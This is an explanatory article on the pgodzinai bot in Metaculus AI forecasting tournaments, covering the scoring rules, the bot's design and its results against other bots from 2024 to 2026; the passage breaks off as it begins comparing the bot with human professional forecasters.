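# Phil Godzin's pgodzinai forecasting bot in the Metaculus AI tournaments

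## Phil Godzin, the Metaculus bot tournaments and how forecasts are scored

Phil Godzin is a staff software engineer with a bachelor's degree in computer science from Columbia University. He built pgodzinai, a bot that competes in forecasting tournaments on Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. A bot here is a program that reads a question, gathers information, prompts one or more large language models (LLMs, AI models trained on text, such as GPT-4o or Claude) and submits a forecast without human help. Metaculus published these details about Godzin, with his permission, in its report on the fourth-quarter 2024 tournament, which pgodzinai won.

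Phil Godzin, a hobbyist, had put between 15 and 40 hours into pgodzinai when it won a Metaculus tournament in 2024. A single win can owe a lot to luck, but the bot kept competing on new questions against rivals that included AI forecasting startups, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* still ranked it in the top ten of 173 bots in spring 2026. Its record is therefore a fairly long public test of what one competent person can get out of commercially available LLMs.

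### The rules

Anyone can view the tournament questions, but only bot accounts can answer them. Metaculus set the rules for the first tournament, in the third quarter of 2024, and the main ones still apply. Metaculus does not allow a "human in the loop". A maker may start the program by hand, but the program must submit the forecast itself, and the maker's opinion on a question must not influence the forecast. Makers also may not preview the bot's forecast on an open question and then adjust the bot. They may change the bot mid-season if they have a better general idea, and they may test it on closed questions. Every forecast needs a comment explaining the reasoning, and prize winners must provide either their code or a description of how the bot works.

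In the first tournament, bots had 24 hours to answer each question. By spring 2026 they had an hour and a half, and a new question opened every two hours, day and night. Only the forecast standing when a question closes counts, so a bot gains nothing by following the news afterwards.

Metaculus also hides human forecasts from the bots. The most useful one to copy would be the Community Prediction, a median of all human users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It beats most of the individuals who contribute to it. The rules still let bots use public forecasts from other platforms, but Metaculus tries to avoid questions with an easy match on another site or in a financial market.

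All the questions are about events whose outcomes nobody can look up yet. One from spring 2026 was about the average US price of gasoline in April. Many researchers have instead tested bots on old questions, which is much quicker but risks leakage. The answer may be in the LLM's training text or in an article that the bot's search returns, and then a high score is poor evidence of forecasting skill. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* made this case in autumn 2024, shortly after the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot, a claim based on a method that others disputed. Live questions prevent leakage, but results take months, a season yields only a few hundred questions, and nobody can later run an improved bot on them under the same conditions.

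### The Pros and the Metac Bots

Ten professional forecasters, the Pros, set the human benchmark. Metaculus chooses them for their track record on the site and for having explained their reasoning clearly, and it pays them so that the questions get enough human attention. Metaculus estimates that all ten have ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform. Each has forecast on at least 176 questions that have since resolved, with a median above 900. A bot that loses to the Pros may still be better than most people who forecast on Metaculus.

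The Pros answer roughly a hundred of each season's questions in a private tournament. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave them three days for each question, and they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots got only the last hour and a half of that period, so they had access to slightly fresher news. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Metaculus picked somewhat harder and more uncertain questions for the Pros than the ones it gave only to bots. By the second quarter of 2025, it was drawing the Pros' questions at random from each week's batch, subject to some scheduling constraints.

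Metaculus also enters its own bots, now called Metac Bots and known in 2024 as mf-bots. They are deliberately simple. Each one generally searches the internet, runs a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submits the combined answer. For a yes/no question, the model has to give the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a short scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. The bots are useful for comparing LLMs because they share nearly the same prompt and differ mainly in the LLM.

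The Metac Bots are also useful for judging bot makers like Godzin. Everything a maker builds around the LLM (the search, the prompts, the sequence of steps, the rules for combining answers) is called scaffolding. If an elaborate bot does no better than the Metac Bot running the same LLM, its scaffolding has probably added little. The comparison is rough because many makers mix several LLMs and may upgrade them during a season, whereas the Metac Bots stay the same throughout. Metaculus ran four Metac Bots, which cannot win prizes, in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 65 in spring 2026.

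### Changes of format

In the third and fourth quarters of 2024, every question had a yes or no answer. Metaculus split questions about quantities into separate yes or no questions, such as whether US GDP growth would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. A bot's forecasts on these questions should be coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability. For example, growth above 4% cannot be more likely than growth above 2%. The early bots were bad at this. When Metaculus split multiple-choice questions in the same way, the bots' probabilities for the options often added up to more than 150%. Godzin designed his bot to address this weakness.

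The tournaments added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. Bots submit a whole probability distribution for a numeric question and a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question. Wilson and Bash, who wrote up that quarter for Metaculus, confirm that earlier tournaments had used neither format. The new formats enforce much of the coherence that bots previously had to work out for themselves. In *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, christian (2025) announced that questions would now open at random times, some for only an hour or two, to make human meddling harder.

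Metaculus ended its quarterly tournaments after the second quarter of 2025. In *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*, it said a four-month season with a $50,000 prize pool, up from $30,000 a quarter, would replace them from 1 September. The season would run alongside MiniBench, a series of two-week, $1,000 contests with automated questions. Metaculus renamed the tournament series FutureEval on 12 February 2026, when the spring season was already under way. It planned no new question types for the summer 2026 season. Results from 2024 and 2026 therefore come from rather different tests, even though the scoring is the same.

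### From probabilities to scores

Every score in these tournaments is based on *p*, the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If a bot forecasts a 12% chance of Yes, *p* is 0.12 if the answer is Yes and 0.88 if it is No. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score as the natural logarithm of *p*. On a yes/no question, this score is 0 for certainty in the right answer and negative otherwise, falling towards minus infinity as *p* approaches zero. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on these questions, so the score is always finite. Numeric questions use the height of the submitted probability curve at the true value instead of *p*.

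The logarithm makes the rule "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Many simpler rules are not proper. If the score were just *p*, and the question were whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who said 5% would average 0.80, while one who gave the correct 17% would average only 0.72. Under the log score, the 17% forecast has the higher average. The log score also penalizes false confidence heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if not.

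The peer score turns this into a comparison. It is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and the log scores of all the others on the same question, multiplied by 100:

**peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ [ln(p) − ln(pᵢ)]**

Here N is the number of other forecasters and pᵢ is the probability that the i-th of them gave to the actual outcome. If three bots give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20% to something that then happens, their peer scores are about +92.8, +22.3 and −115.1, which sum to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. The score adjusts for difficulty, since nobody loses many points on a question that everyone forecasts badly. The drawback is that it depends on how good the other forecasters are, so a bot's peer score will fall if they improve and it doesn't.

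A head-to-head score is a peer score with only two participants, for example a team of bots and the team of Pros. For a question that resolves Yes, Metaculus gives it as:

**head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot forecast / Pro forecast)**

If a question resolves No, the formula uses the probabilities of No instead. In December 2024, pgodzinai gave a 12% probability of Yes on a question about temperatures in Miami and Anchorage, while the Pros' median was 86%. The question resolved Yes, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.12/0.86), or −196.9. If it had resolved No, the bot would have scored 100 × ln(0.88/0.14), or about +183.8.

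Average scores are much smaller, because wins and losses on single questions largely cancel. For example, over a long run of questions where the true chance is always 50%, a forecaster who randomly says 30% or 70% has an expected score of 100 × ½ × [ln(0.3/0.5) + ln(0.7/0.5)] against one who always says 50%, a loss of about 8.7 points a question. (Metaculus uses this example but gives the figure as 8.9.) If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of either 1.9% or 27% loses about as much on average. An average gap of nine points is therefore a real difference in quality, about what one would expect from a forecaster who is regularly off by a moderate amount.

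Two further measures help explain where a gap comes from. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About a fifth of the events a forecaster calls 20% likely should occur. Discrimination is the average forecast on questions that resolved Yes minus the average on those that resolved No. A forecaster can be well calibrated without any discrimination. In spring 2026, 33% of the yes/no questions resolved Yes, so a bot that answered 33% to all of them would have had perfect calibration overall but zero discrimination, because its forecasts would have been the same for questions that resolved Yes and those that resolved No.

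### Ranking and uncertainty

The leaderboard ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, with zero for any question they skipped. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that each bot's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, so doubling the total quadruples the share. A bot that averages 10 points over 300 questions therefore ranks above one that averages 20 over 100. A high average over few questions is often luck, and adding up the scores gives makers a reason to answer every question. According to Metaculus, two bots that finished 22nd and 24th in the second quarter of 2025 had averages that would have put them in the top five. It therefore helps a hobbyist a good deal to have a program that runs reliably for months, quite apart from how well it forecasts.

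Related questions get less weight in the sum. If 15 questions are about which countries will confirm cases of the same disease, their answers will tend to be correlated, and counting all 15 in full would overstate the evidence about forecasting skill. Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N+1)/(N+1), so each question in a group of three counts half. When Metaculus applied these weights to the leaderboard of September 2024, one bot with more than 100 forecasts dropped from 18th to 36th.

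Metaculus reports most average scores with a 95% confidence interval to account for luck in which questions came up. To calculate it, Metaculus divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the (weighted) number of questions, multiplies the result by about 2, and goes that far above and below the average. If the season were repeated many times with fresh questions of the same kind, about 95% of these intervals would contain the bot's true long-run average. This assumes that questions are independent and that there are no extreme outliers. Forecasting scores do have outliers, but a second method based on resampling the data gave similar results for bots with enough questions.

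The ranges are wide. With 100 questions and a standard deviation of 50 points, which is realistic for these comparisons, the range extends about 10 points either way, so a range around the nine-point gap described above could easily include zero. Halving the range would take four times as many questions. When a range includes zero, the data don't show which side is better, but they don't show that the two are equal either. One reader of the Metaculus report on the fourth quarter of 2024 commented that a study with a single question could also have found no significant difference.

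Comparing dozens of bots with the Pros one at a time would create another problem, since a few would look good by chance. If 100 fair coins are each tossed five times, about three will come up heads every time. Metaculus therefore makes one main comparison. It picks a team of bots using only questions that the Pros did not answer, combines the team's forecasts, and compares the result with the Pros' combined forecast on the questions both groups answered. In 2024 the team could have one to ten members, depending on which size had been most accurate on the bot-only questions. Since the first quarter of 2025, the team has been the ten bots with the highest total scores on the bot-only questions.

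## How pgodzinai works, as disclosed by Godzin and Metaculus

The fullest public description of pgodzinai is in Metaculus's February 2025 report on the tournament the bot had just won. The bot grouped related questions, searched for news about them, put what it found into a long prompt, and then averaged answers from two LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Godzin did no extra training on either model, and none of the bot's steps was unusual even in 2024.

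### Grouping related questions

The bot first asked an LLM to group related questions, then forecast each group together. Many of these questions were pieces of a larger question that Metaculus had split up, such as whether Joe Biden would sign more than two executive orders, more than three, or more than four. A bot that answers each piece separately can't check that its forecasts are consistent, because it has no access to its other answers.

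Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, measured how badly bots did at this in the previous quarter. One question was whether the total value of cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion on 29 September 2024. Two others split that outcome into more than $2 trillion and between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The probabilities of the two parts must add up to the probability of the whole. Across all such questions, the parts added up to 1.02 times the whole in the Pros' median forecast and 1.24 times in the median forecast of the nine-bot team. At that ratio, a team that gave the whole a 50% chance would give the parts a total of 62%. Most individual bots were considerably worse.

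Incoherent forecasts like these lose points whatever happens. Suppose three yes/no questions each cover one of three options, and a bot gives each option 50%. Exactly one will occur, so the bot's log scores add up to 3 × ln(0.5), or −2.08. If it scales the forecasts down to 33% each, the total is ln(1/3) + 2 × ln(2/3), or −1.91. On Metaculus' scale, that is a gain of 17 points, nearly 6 per question, without any new information about the subject. The gain in the tournament rankings would be smaller, since Metaculus gives related questions less weight.

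Godzin suspects that a lot of his success came from this step. Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, similarly said in Vox in May 2025 that bots forced to be consistent do better. Arithmetic supports this view, but direct evidence is lacking. Metaculus compared 33 features of bots with their scores in spring 2026, but did not include consistency across questions. Godzin expected to lose some of his advantage in the first quarter of 2025, when new question formats would enforce coherence for everyone. His bot still came second on that quarter's yes/no questions, according to Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025).

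Grouping also carries a risk. If the LLM misunderstands the topic that a group of questions shares, it will probably get all of them wrong, even though its forecasts will be consistent with each other.

### Searching for information

Godzin's bot used both Perplexity, whose models search the web and write up an answer, and AskNews, a service that supplies news articles. Many other bots in late 2024 used one or the other. Godzin gave Perplexity several paragraphs of instructions, with separate advice for competitions (elections, chess tournaments), market prices and diseases, so that it would focus on the right news for each. The bot also fetched as many recent and older articles from AskNews as it could, and an LLM then summarized only the relevant ones for the final prompt.

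Metaculus has tried to find out which search service is best by running bots with the same LLM and much the same prompt but different services. Wilson and Bash did this for the first quarter of 2025, and Metaculus repeated it for the second-quarter report and for spring 2026.

| Season | LLM | Highest score | Where the other main service came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | o1 | AskNews | Perplexity behind |
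| Q2 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | AskNews | Perplexity second |
| Q2 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity | AskNews third, behind two Perplexity models |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity | AskNews second |

These leads are too small to mean much. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* called AskNews' advantage noticeable but not statistically significant. In spring 2026, the bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 points per question (95% interval −2.04 to 8.99) and the one with AskNews averaged 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). The AskNews interval also overlapped with that of a bot that did no research, so the test is unlikely to distinguish between two news services. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews its comparisons from three seasons of 2025, also concludes that no service was consistently or significantly ahead.

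There is slightly more support for using two services at once. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* collected answers from 39 makers in fall 2025, 29 of them prize winners. The winners used an average of 1.75 research sources and the others 1.00, and the number of sources correlated with the total score at 0.42. But a total score also rewards a bot for answering more questions, and a maker who adds a second source has probably taken more care over the rest of the bot. In spring 2026, when Metaculus used average scores and included only bots with at least 100 forecasts, the correlation fell to 0.19, which could easily be chance. It was 0.06 for AskNews alone and −0.11 for Perplexity.

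How a bot searches may matter more than which search provider it uses. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which the LLM decides what to search for and uses the results of each search to choose the next one. It reports a close relationship between search quality and forecast quality. According to Metaculus, this iterative method beat a single round of searching in the system's tests. Removing search made the system's Brier score, a measure of squared error, 3.6 times worse on live questions. The description of pgodzinai mentions no follow-up searches, so its research in 2024 was probably fairly simple by later standards.

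### The prompt

GPT-4o and Claude received the same final prompt, which described the model as a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record), listed some principles of forecasting, and explained how proper scoring works. It also advised treating 0.5% as very different from 5%, because a forecast of 0.5% scores 230 points lower if the event happens.

In the prompt, Godzin also warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes. These warnings addressed a known fault, as Liptay found in the third quarter of 2024 that events to which the bot team gave 29% happened only 12% of the time. Liptay suggested a mathematical correction that would, for example, turn 30% into 20%. Godzin instead wrote his correction into the prompt and left the model to apply it.

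Nobody has compared the two methods on pgodzinai, but evidence supports the mathematical one. Metaculus applied Platt scaling, a formula fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, to bot forecasts from the first half of 2025. The scaling improved the Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016, a small but statistically significant gain.

A fixed base rate can also go out of date. Metaculus reported that only 20% of the yes/no questions in the second quarter of 2025 resolved Yes. A forecaster with no other information who always said 35% would have lost about 5 points per question to one who always said 20%. A real bot would lose less because it also has research on each question, and Godzin may have changed the 35% figure by then.

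Surveys give mixed evidence on base rates. Among the fall 2025 prize winners, makers who had their bots calculate base rates rigorously tended to score higher (correlation 0.38). In spring 2026 the correlation was 0.02. Both figures concern calculating how often a particular kind of event happens, which is harder and probably more useful than quoting one percentage for the whole website.

The single prompt that pgodzinai used for two companies' models may not have suited both. Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, later built a program that searched for better forecasting prompts. He tentatively found that the best ones for GPT-4.1 also worked well with two other OpenAI models but not with Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. Even for GPT-4.1, the improvement did not carry over to a live tournament. Metaculus reports that in fall 2025 the bot with the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question,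 while the bot with the ordinary prompt averaged 4.71. Given these results, and because pgodzinai's prompt is not public, there is little basis for crediting much of its success to the prompt's wording.

### Combining eight forecasts

The bot ran the prompt three times with GPT-4o and five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then discarded the two most extreme of the eight probabilities and averaged the other six. Godzin did not use o1-preview, the LLM in that quarter's best Metac Bot.

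The published description does not define "most extreme", and the definition matters. For example, eight invented forecasts of 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25, 40 and 60% have a mean of 25% and a median of 19%.

| Rule | Discarded | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the lowest and the highest | 10%, 60% | 21.7% |
| Drop the two furthest from the median | 40%, 60% | 16.7% |

If the event happens, the first rule scores 26 points more than the second. If it doesn't, the second scores 6 points more. The first is the usual way to trim an average. The second removes more of the influence of a pair of runs that have gone astray in the same direction, but it also removes a well-founded minority view. (Forecasters sometimes call a probability extreme when it is close to 0 or 100%. On that reading the bot would drop 10% and 12% and arrive at 29.7%, which seems an unlikely thing to want.)

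The plain mean of several forecasts always scores at least as well as those forecasts score on average, because of the shape of the logarithm. In the example, a forecast of 25% beats a run picked at random by an average of 17 points if the event happens and 3 points if it doesn't. An average that leaves some runs out doesn't have this guarantee, though trimming may still help if the discarded runs tend to be mistakes.

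Averaging also cancels some of the random error in single runs, but only the part that the runs don't share. If each run's error has variance σ² and any two runs' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of *n* runs is:

**σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]**

With a correlation of 0.5, eight runs reduce the variance to 56% of its original value, and a hundred would reduce it only to about 50%. Mixing two companies' models probably lowers the correlation somewhat. But all eight runs use the same research, so an error in it, such as the wrong market value for Nvidia that pgodzinai used in December 2024, can skew all eight forecasts.

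Among the 19 prize winners who answered Metaculus's survey after the second quarter of 2025, those who aggregated several forecasts scored 1,799 points more on average, with a 95% interval of 1,017 to 2,582. Metaculus adjusted these scores for the number of questions each bot answered, and pgodzinai's adjusted score was 4,837. Nineteen replies are too few for the interval to be very reliable, and makers who aggregated may have differed in other ways.

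In the spring 2026 survey, by contrast, Metaculus found that a bot's average score correlated weakly and negatively with aggregating (−0.19) and with combining more than one model (−0.10). Neither correlation is statistically significant. I doubt that aggregation had become harmful. Of the previous season's winners, 86% already aggregated, so the survey may have had only a few bots that didn't aggregate to compare against.

 

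Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison of bot teams with the Pros supports combining a moderate number of forecasts. The best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and the differences among those small teams were mostly noise. Teams much larger than ten did worse because they included weaker bots. The comparison combined separate bots, which differ from one another more than repeated runs of one prompt do.

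### What is still unknown

Metaculus confirmed after the 2024 win that Godzin's code was not public, and his full prompts aren't public either. Panshul42's maker, whose bot finished just ahead of pgodzinai in the second quarter of 2025, released his code. Metaculus checked the code and comments of that quarter's winners for rule violations. This gives some assurance that pgodzinai forecasts on its own, but doesn't show which parts of the bot are useful.

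The largest gap is that no one has published a test of pgodzinai with one step removed. A second copy, identical except that it handled every question separately, could have shown how much grouping helped. Without such a test, Godzin's explanation is a plausible guess, though he knows the bot best. In its account of the win, Metaculus also allows that he may just have been extremely lucky.

Little information is available about later versions. Godzin said he planned to add Gemini and DeepSeek models for the first quarter of 2025, but there is no public confirmation that he did. Metaculus confirms that the bot used AskNews in the second quarter. The 2024 description covers only yes/no questions, so it doesn't explain how pgodzinai produces the probability distributions that numeric questions have required since 2025. Godzin may have contributed to *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*,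 a collection of tips from 37 participants in the spring 2026 season, but the tips are anonymous.

Godzin has almost certainly changed the LLMs his bot uses. According to Metaculus, the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered the spring 2026 survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Metaculus did not name them, but Godzin was very probably among them, because pgodzinai finished seventh and prize winners had to answer the survey.

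## Results against other bots, 2024 to 2026

pgodzinai finished near the top of the leaderboard in at least three seasons, while the number of bots in the tournament roughly quadrupled. It won by a wide margin in the fourth quarter of 2024. In the later seasons with a known result, it was one of several strong bots. The table also lists the best Metac Bot of each season, and dashes mark gaps in the record.

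| Season | Bots | pgodzinai's place | Prize | Best Metac Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | – | – | 4th (GPT-4o) |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 1st | $9,658 | 6th (o1-preview) |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | Below the top three prize winners | – | 1st (o1) |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | 2nd among bots eligible for prizes | $4,563 | 2nd (o3) |
| Fall 2025 | 134 | – | – | 10th with a modified search, 14th without |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | 7th | – | 18th (GPT-5.1) |

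In the third quarter of 2024, the quarter before its win, pgodzinai probably either did less well or didn't enter. When Metaculus announced the winners, it praised two other bots, MWG and histerio, for their consistency because they had come second and third the quarter before, but it didn't praise pgodzinai for consistency.

On the 280 questions that only bots answered, pgodzinai averaged 13.2 points (95% interval 8.3 to 18.1). An average bot would do that well less than once in two million seasons, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation, even for the best of 44 bots. Its lead over the runner-up, MWG, is less certain. MWG averaged 8.8 (3.3 to 14.4), the highest score among the other bots that answered more than half of the questions. If the two averages were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −3 to 12. The winner of a large field has also usually had some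 luck, so the lead would probably be smaller next time.

Over the whole season, pgodzinai won $9,658 and MWG won $4,477. Prizes are proportional to the square of the total score, so pgodzinai's total must have been about 47% higher than MWG's.

In the second quarter of 2025, according to Metaculus, pgodzinai won $4,563 and the winner, Panshul42, won $7,550. Panshul42 had 5,899 points, so by the same calculation pgodzinai must have had about 4,590. The Metac Bot running OpenAI's o3 had 5,131, so pgodzinai was third at best among the 96 bots.

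In spring 2026, pgodzinai placed seventh with an average score of 13.5 (9.4 to 17.6). The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 (15.2 to 22.6), but Metaculus concluded that none of the top ten was clearly better than the rest. pgodzinai's total of 4,002 points is 297 times its average, so it must have answered every scored question, which helped its placing. CumulativeBot averaged 16.0 but answered only 246 questions and placed eighth. By average score, pgodzinai would have been ninth among the top ten. Hobbyists like Godzin made seven of those ten bots. Metaculus scheduled another season for summer 2026, but the spring result is pgodzinai's latest known placing.

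### Why scores from different seasons are hard to compare

pgodzinai's averages of 13.2 in 2024 and 13.5 in 2026 look almost the same, but its forecasts may have improved a lot in between, because peer scores depend on the rivals. Suppose a bot gives 80% to the outcome that occurs and each of its nine rivals gives 70%. The bot scores about 13 points. If three of those rivals give 40% instead, the same forecast scores 32.

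The Metac Bot running GPT-4o changed little, but fell from 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 to 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in the next three. Metaculus considers this weak evidence that the other bots got better. During that time, OpenAI made slight changes to GPT-4o, and Metaculus changed the bot's news source and parts of its prompt. The Metac Bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a much less regular record, placing 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th.

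If rivals improved, pgodzinai also had to improve to keep its average at 13. But the 2026 field included 65 Metac Bots, some of them running weak LLMs, and weak rivals raise everyone else's scores. The 2024 average also covers just the yes/no questions that only bots answered, while the 2026 average covers the whole season and all question formats.

### The first quarter of 2025 as a test of coherence

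As Godzin had expected, his bot fell back in the first quarter of 2025, when the new formats enforced some coherence in every bot's forecasts. Metaculus awarded the top three prizes to manticAI, acm_bot and GreeneiBot2. Wilson and Bash report that manticAI placed third when the Metac Bots are included, so pgodzinai placed sixth at best.

Grouping related questions was probably not pgodzinai's only strength. If coherence had been its main strength, it should have lost ground on numeric and multiple-choice questions, where the format now did much to keep every bot's forecasts coherent. It should also have lost ground on yes/no questions, because Metaculus no longer had to split so many larger questions into pieces. But it came second on the yes/no questions, behind manticAI and ahead of GreeneiBot2 and acm_bot. This evidence is limited, since a rank gives little information about the size of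 a lead, and some of the yes/no questions may still have been related.

The poorer overall result has other possible explanations. Numeric questions required new code, and several makers had trouble with it. One prize-winning team told Metaculus it had lost a lot of points because of bugs in its numeric system, and another maker said his bot had been "really bad" at these questions. The Metac Bot running o1 came first overall but only fifth on yes/no questions, so Godzin's bot was not the only one that did relatively badly on the new formats. Rival makers had also started using newer LLMs, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, and Godzin had planned to change his own mix of models.

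In the next quarter, the second of 2025, about 42% of the questions were numeric or multiple-choice, and pgodzinai still came second among the bots eligible for prizes. This is evidence against the idea that the new formats permanently removed its advantage. The most likely explanation is that coherence gave it part of its lead in 2024, and that it then lost points on the new formats until Godzin adapted it. A proper test would run the 2024 version on both the old and new formats against the same rivals.

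### Did the LLMs or the scaffolding earn the score?

Most of pgodzinai's forecasts in late 2024 came from the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Metac Bot running the same LLM averaged 6.2 (−0.4 to 12.7) on the bot-only questions, seven points less than pgodzinai. The Metac Bot running o1-preview, a reasoning model that Godzin did not use, averaged 4.6 (−2.7 to 12.0). These gaps suggest that Godzin's scaffolding helped, but the intervals overlap. If the averages were independent, pgodzinai's advantage over the Claude bot could be from about −1 to 15 points. When Metaculus added the questions that the Pros had also answered, the o1-preview bot scored higher than the Claude bot, averaging 6.6 compared with 3.6.

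Some of pgodzinai's advantage may also have come from combining Claude with GPT-4o rather than from its research or prompt. Metaculus did not run a simple bot that averaged the same mix of runs, which would have been the fairest comparison.

Metaculus concluded in 2025 that the LLM mattered more than the scaffolding. Its main evidence was that the Metac Bot running o1 came first in the first quarter and the one running o3 came second in the next. Most competitors finished below these simple bots, even though Metaculus had made its template bot available to all of them. Most bot makers had avoided o1 and o3 because of the cost. The results therefore show that a simple bot with an excellent LLM can beat elaborate bots with cheaper ones, but not how much scaffolding would add to the excellent LLM.

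Comparing two bots that use the same LLM is more informative. These are the two clearest cases from the first half of 2025:

| Season and LLM | Maker's bot | Metac Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025, GPT-4o | twsummerbot: 5.5 (0.4 to 10.6), 8th | −5.5 (−9.6 to −1.5), 44th |
| Q2 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TomL2bot: 9.5 (5.2 to 13.9), 8th | 4.6 (−0.4 to 9.6), 18th |

twsummerbot let the LLM decide which tools to use, and its lead of 11 points is statistically significant. TomL2bot was simpler. Its maker, a former Metaculus employee who had written the original Metac Bot prompts, concentrated on the final prompt, combined several forecasts, and capped them to avoid extreme probabilities. Both bots stand out because few other makers clearly beat the Metac Bot with the same LLM. Good scaffolding can evidently make a large difference, but most of the scaffolding that people built in early 2025 did not.

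This changed once nearly everyone had a good LLM. In fall 2025, 34 of the 39 makers who answered Metaculus's survey used a frontier model, one of the most capable then available. According to Metaculus, the top five bots beat simple bots with the same LLM by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that frontier models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding would be worth roughly six to twelve months of LLM progress. That figure is probably too high for scaffolding in general, because a top-five bot is likely to have had good luck as well as good design. Part of the benefit may also come from spending more on computing. The top 15 bots in the survey spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 in the bottom half.

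Metaculus' *FutureEval* adds that scaffolding helps this much only "on top of the right model", and that prompting alone cannot bring a weaker LLM up to the level of frontier models. This fits the results of twsummerbot, whose scaffolding greatly improved GPT-4o's performance, but not enough to beat the simple bot running o1.

Spring 2026 was the first season in which no Metac Bot reached the top ten. Metaculus attributes this to better scaffolding. GreeneiBot2, for example, ran several kinds of research in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question. But the leading makers also used newer LLMs, mostly GPT-5.4, while the best Metac Bot ran GPT-5.1. Reaching the top ten was also harder with 173 bots than with 45.

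The effect of a newer LLM is uncertain. Among the Metac Bots, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort averaged 11.3, and GPT-5.2 at the same setting averaged 8.6. (These averages are against other Metac Bots only, so they are not comparable with pgodzinai's 13.5.) The reasoning setting mattered more, as GPT-5.1 averaged only 4.6 at standard effort with the rest of the bot unchanged. Metaculus compared eight LLMs at two levels of effort, and the higher level scored better every time. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, though the comparisons are not fully independent because they used the same questions.

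The 2024 comparison is the only reasonably direct one for pgodzinai, and it suggests that Godzin's scaffolding helped. The bot's good result in 2026 is harder to interpret without details of the later versions.

### Hours of work

Godzin had spent a total of 15 to 40 hours on his bot in 2024, and he chose the 16-to-40-hour category in the survey for the second quarter of 2025. These ranges are so wide that he may have added many hours in between or almost none. Among 12 of the 2024 prize winners, seven had spent more than 40 hours and four had spent less than 15. The makers of Panshul42 and CumulativeBot, who finished just above and below Godzin in the prize ranking for the second quarter of 2025, had each spent between 41 and 80 hours.

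Metaculus has compared the hours bot makers spent with their results in four surveys. A positive correlation in the table means that makers who spent more time tended to do better.

| Season | Makers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11 | −0.43 |
| Q2 2025 | 19 | 0.20 |
| Fall 2025 | 39 | 0.08 |
| Spring 2026 | 41 | 0.32 |

The first figure uses leaderboard places and the others use scores, but the figures clearly don't show a strong, stable relationship. Even the spring 2026 result could easily be chance. It is one of 33 correlations in Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, and none remained significant after Metaculus adjusted for the number of tests.

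The surveys probably also understate the benefit of spending more time on a bot, because only prize winners had to answer them. Makers who spent little time and did badly usually didn't reply, so the surveys include too many who succeeded with little effort. In spring 2026, 62% of the makers in the analysis had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participants. In the fall 2025 survey, most of the makers who hadn't won had spent very little time on their bots, and everyone who reported more than 80 hours had won a prize. About 40 hours was enough for Godzin, but it isn't possible to tell from the surveys how often that much work leads to a poor result.

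More work can also make a bot worse. One maker told Metaculus that a fairly simple bot came 20th in fall 2025 but dropped to about 63rd in spring 2026, after the maker added more research steps and mathematical adjustments. The maker blamed not testing the changes one at a time. One change made the bot skip questions when it hadn't found enough information, and a good bot loses points by skipping. But the field also grew from 134 bots to 173, so the changes may not account for the whole drop.

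## Results against human forecasters

pgodzinai's most direct test against people came in the fourth quarter of 2024, when it was the entire bot team. On the bot-only questions that decided the size of the team, pgodzinai by itself narrowly outscored the median forecast of the top two bots (29.0 to 28.4 on a rescaled log score) and every larger team up to ten.

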